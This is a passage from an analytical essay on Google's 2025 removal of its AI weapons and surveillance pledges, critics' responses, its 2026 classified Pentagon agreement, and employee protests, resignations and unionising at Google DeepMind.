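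Some supporters stand to gain from military AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has lobbied Washington to buy AI drones and owns a company, White Stork, that may eventually supply them. Their arguments therefore deserve close examination, but the war in Ukraine has also influenced the views of people with no such stake. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who once pushed for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, told NBC News in 2026 that the war had made the relationship between AI and the military "more complicated". The Executive Brief's *Geoffrey Hinton says Ukraine made military AI “more complicated”* reports that he remains uneasy about the technology.

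Ukraine also illustrates an advantage of a case-by-case test over a flat ban. An air-defence missile that brings down a crewed bomber is a weapon that injures people, but it may save many more in the city below. On a plain reading, the 2018 clause barred Google from designing AI for that missile, however many lives it would save. A reviewer using the 2025 text could take those lives into account and approve the work, while refusing to help with a missile meant for attacks on cities. Supporters can fairly say this is closer to how most people think about self-defence.

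But customers can use the same component for both defence and attack. Software that recognises an incoming aircraft may need little change to recognise one on the ground, and a government that starts out defending itself may later attack. Google could have made a narrow exception to the weapons clause for air defence and kept the rest of the exclusion. Ng's argument from duty to American soldiers would still count against that compromise, since soldiers need offensive weapons too. His argument also has little bearing on Google's foreign customers.

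### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to keep the laboratory's technology out of military use. By 2025 it was selling DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. In the April 2025 interview, Perrigo raised the promise and asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to pursue human-level AI. Hassabis said no. He said Google had "updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, but that "nothing's changed about our principles". The fundamental idea, he said, had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

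Google DeepMind's leaders described the same test to staff at a meeting in January 2026, which Business Insider reported on in March from a recording. Tom Lue, the laboratory's vice president of global affairs, said Google was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot's account of that report. Lue said Google had a "robust process" for checking such work against the AI Principles, and that the "north star" of the analysis was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks", as quoted by Claw Times. Hassabis told staff he was comfortable with the approach.

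Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon, rejects this defence. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, points out that Hassabis had co-written the announcement of the new principles, which no longer contained the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Turner argues that Hassabis could not then say that nothing had changed: "Both statements cannot be true." Turner also objects to calling the remaining test a principle, because a promise to decide each case when it comes up cannot be broken. He describes a principle as a commitment that people make in advance, so that they cannot talk themselves out of it when a particular deal looks attractive.

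On the first point, a defender could say that Turner reads one sentence too literally, because Hassabis had acknowledged the update moments earlier and was claiming that the basic test had survived it. That claim is true, since the 2018 principles required benefits to substantially exceed risks in both their first objective and their first exclusion. But they also separately banned weapons, even those that passed the test. Hassabis spoke as if the test had been all of the old principles, and left out the weapons ban that Google's employees had fought for.

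A better reply to Turner's second point is that a requirement to weigh benefits and risks can bind someone in advance. Many serious rules require judgement at the time. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a commander can break that rule. But such requirements bind mainly when other people can examine the judgement, as a court can with a commander's decision. Google's own staff weigh the benefits and risks of contracts from which Google profits, and the company does not have to publish their reasoning. In Paris, Hassabis expressed confidence in Google's committees and the senior people on them. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department in August 2026, which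 raised fears for the team's independence.

A defender could also point out that Google never promised to keep the old list permanently, since it ended by saying that "this list may evolve" as Google gained experience. If Google could interpret the exclusions narrowly enough to sign Nimbus, the public may have lost less from their deletion than it seems, and Google is at least more candid in the new text about how it decides. But the old list still constrained Google somewhat, because it could not take on a project that was plainly a weapon without breaking its published commitment or changing it publicly. Google can now approve such a project without altering its principles.

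## How critics read the change, and what Google has done since

Critics of the 2025 revision agreed that Google had dropped a commitment, but disagreed about how much that commitment had been worth. No Tech for Apartheid called the change a betrayal of workers. Rights groups and scholars objected that Google had replaced a clear limit with vague language. Some people who later left Google concluded that companies abandon voluntary pledges once they become expensive to keep.

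### The campaign's charge of betrayal

No Tech for Apartheid responded a week after the announcement with a statement, *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025). The campaign wrote that the limits on military and surveillance technology were "specific concessions" to the outcry over Maven, and that executives had betrayed workers' trust by removing them.

The campaign also blamed Nimbus. It had warned for years that military contracts would change Google's policies, and it argued that the war in Gaza had given Google a "clear case study" to show other armed forces. By keeping the contract and dismissing about 50 protesters, Google had shown that it could resist pressure from staff. This account fits the order of events, but the campaign offered no internal document or testimony linking Nimbus to the decision to rewrite the principles.

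In the same statement, the campaign dismissed Google's commitment to ethical work as "always toothless PR". That is hard to reconcile with the charge of betrayal, because workers lose little when a company withdraws a promise that never restrained it. The claims can both be true if "toothless" means that nobody outside management could enforce the promise. The Maven protesters got Google to publish principles, but Google still decided how to interpret them.

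"Always" goes too far, however, because Google cited the principles when it withdrew from the JEDI contract, and the campaign itself wrote that they had "restricted" executives from building military technology. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) says it is unclear how far Google followed its old principles, but that workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project.

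The campaign cited Google's cuts to its diversity programmes the same week as evidence of its motive for removing the pledges. Fiona Cicconi, Google's head of people operations, reportedly told staff that the cuts would protect government contracts from "risk". The campaign called the two decisions "deeply related". It also said that the Defense Department accounts for 90% of the value of government AI contracts, and asked why else Google would remove the pledges.

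Cicconi's explanation suggests that Google was willing to change a policy to protect its federal business, but it did not concern the AI Principles. There is no sign that the weapons pledge endangered contracts Google already held, as a diversity programme might. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, as The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* notes.

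The pledge could have kept Google from winning future work, though, which makes the campaign's suspicion more plausible. In July 2025, five months after the revision, Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes of AI tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google and three other companies agreed to build tools for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The campaign had asked whether Google would now make custom AI for militaries, and this contract is some evidence that it would. However, many of the released documents are heavily redacted, and a prototype for a military is not necessarily a weapon. A commercial motive does not rule out Google's stated one, since executives could want the contracts and also believe that democracies should lead in AI.

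### Vague language and the case for regulation

EPIC, an American privacy group, accused Google of breaking its promise and urged it to honour the old commitments in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the new mention of human rights "almost meaningless". The centre acknowledged that the change might look cosmetic, but argued that it mattered because governments already use AI surveillance to persecute people, as China does with the Uyghurs. It asked Google to explain in detail which safeguards would replace the old limits. Computer Weekly reported in *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* that Google did not respond when asked whether it would place any limits on military uses.

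Some of these critics made the old rules sound stronger than they were. Human Rights Watch wrote that Google had ruled out AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, but the pledge covered only surveillance that violated international norms. Its headline also overstated what Google had done. Google dropped a ban and spoke of supporting national security, but it did not announce any weapons work. The critics were still right that the new text commits Google to less than the old one did.

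Human Rights Watch concluded that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) made the same argument, calling self-regulation by technology companies a "facade", but also asked Google to restore its limits.

Amnesty was right to ask for both, because the law leaves a gap that the pledges used to cover. The EU's AI Act bans most live facial recognition in public places, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that the act excludes military uses. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but they mainly govern those who fight, not companies deciding what to sell.

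Governments are also Google's customers, and some have resisted tighter rules. Computer Weekly reported that the United States, Britain and Israel were among the few countries opposing binding controls on AI weapons in 2024. Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI in April 2026. One advocacy group was proposing a "five-second rule" to give the person overseeing an AI weapon enough time to think before approving its decision.

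### What former insiders concluded

Alex Turner reached a similar conclusion about voluntary pledges after trying to influence Google from inside. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, insisted on guarantees against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation previously reserved for foreign companies.

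Turner drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight arrangements that Google could offer instead. Demis Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment, and Google signed its own deal a few weeks later. Turner had also hoped that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

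Turner infers from the lack of binding restrictions in the final deal that Dean made no such threat. That inference is weak because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on such restrictions, so Google's only alternative may have been to refuse the deal. Dean later left Google but has not publicly linked the departure to the agreement.

Turner concludes more broadly that society "cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep to its limits under this kind of pressure, but also that it can lose a lot by doing so. Turner therefore wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that companies cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. Google could decline all of these except legislation, as it declined Turner's proposal.

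### The 2026 Pentagon agreement

The Pentagon was using Gemini widely before the agreement. It launched GenAI.mil, an AI portal for its staff, with Gemini in December 2025, and the following March Google made AI agents available to the Pentagon's workforce of three million on unclassified systems. Grok and ChatGPT did not join the portal until August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

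Google extended this access to classified networks on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It did so by amending an existing contract. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms, which let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google has not published the contract.

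Under the reported terms, Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two purposes that most worried staff: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons and target selection that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports the argument of Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, that this wording signals such uses would be unwelcome but has no legal force, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and ordering fire.

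The wording also omits surveillance of people abroad. The 2018 pledge relied on international norms and did not distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Even inside the United States, a limit to lawful uses permits a great deal of surveillance. Legal experts told Fortune that agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

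Google has little power to prevent uses it dislikes. The agreement gives it no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios. Bullock believes Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use, but cautions that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and that other clauses may weaken OpenAI's assurances. Google also cannot see what people do with Gemini on isolated classified networks, the same problem its staff had foreseen with Nimbus.

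The 2018 pledges might not have stopped this agreement. Google is selling access to a general-purpose model, which the old principles treated leniently, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. But the agreement leaves room for the Pentagon to use Gemini to select targets under human oversight. Under the old weapons clause, Google would have had to explain why that did not "directly facilitate" injury, which it no longer has to do.

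Google defends giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on "industry-standard" terms as a responsible way to support national security. Its spokesperson cited logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples, and said Google still supported a "consensus" against using AI for mass surveillance of the American public or for weapons without proper human supervision. These examples are mostly uncontroversial, but the contract is not limited to them. Google's commitment to the consensus is also weaker because it has no veto and must adjust its filters on request.

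The Pentagon argues more persuasively that private companies should not have the final say over how the armed forces use their tools. An elected government has a stronger claim to make those decisions than Google's executives do. That is a good reason to follow the law where it sets limits, but few laws cover military AI. The government's claim also does not oblige a company to sell its tools for every lawful purpose.

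### The drone contest Google left

Google has turned down some military work since the revision. It dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after the Pentagon had chosen Google's submission to advance. The company gave notice on 11 February 2026, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

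The contest began with turning spoken commands such as "left" into digital instructions. Later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", according to *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's repost of Bloomberg's story. Some Google workers on the project were disappointed to leave it. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir were among the companies chosen to compete. Anthropic had also applied, after deciding that the work did not cross its red lines.

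Google stayed out of a project that came close to building a weapon, even though its revised principles contain no weapons ban. This is the best evidence against the view that Google will now build anything a military wants. The Next Web suggests that Google distinguishes between making specific weapons and selling general AI that a military might use for them. The 2018 principles drew much the same distinction, so in this respect Google's conduct may have changed less than its written principles.

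However, Google did enter the contest, and Bloomberg does not report what the ethics review concluded. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". Its spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review. Google had been open about the role of its principles in the JEDI withdrawal, so staff and the public could use that decision to judge later contracts. They cannot use the drone decision in the same way, because Google has not acknowledged that ethics played any part in it.

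### How much leverage staff still have

More than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter on the day Google signed the agreement. They asked him to refuse all classified work, warning that harmful uses otherwise "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. About a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

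| | Maven, 2018 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,600 by June | More than 600 at first, about 1,000 a week later |
| Main demand | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Refuse all classified work |
| Timing | During the contract, before a decision on renewal | The day Google signed |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google kept the agreement |

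Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened workers' position, and that companies now think AI may replace engineers. Staff also find it harder to organise. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists. A Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because management had never clearly announced it.

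Google staff can still organise in large numbers. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported a July petition with almost as many signatures as the Maven letter. The response supports Laura Nolan's point about insecurity, but it also suggests that fewer employees were willing to sign a protest against military work. Google's position had also changed, since it could leave Maven in 2018 with few consequences but by 2026 had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing.

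Resignations did not change Google's decision either. Turner left on 9 June 2026. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director also resigned that month over the military contracts and accused management of losing its "moral compass". Sofia Liguori, who had used AI at Google DeepMind to make electricity grids more efficient, stopped working the day after the announcement by taking sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she formally resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

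Liguori did help win a concession on speech. Google's employment contracts banned staff for life from disparaging the company, and she criticised it publicly despite the risk of a lawsuit. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, Breese reports. Google also planned to ease the terms for new hires and was considering changes to existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Until it changes existing contracts, former employees have to rely on another voluntary promise from Google.

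UK staff at Google DeepMind are now seeking more lasting power through a union. Their effort began in February 2025, when Google removed the pledges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. On 12 November 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The union would represent roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people. Organisers want Google to end its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and give individual employees the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

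Google says it has acted in good faith throughout, while the Communication Workers Union says managers refused to negotiate seriously. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that management also argues a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts the company accepts. This is a serious obstacle, because UK law generally limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays. Even so, a recognised union could put pressure on Google in other ways, because its members would include researchers whom Google would struggle to replace. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, though she did not think one was close.
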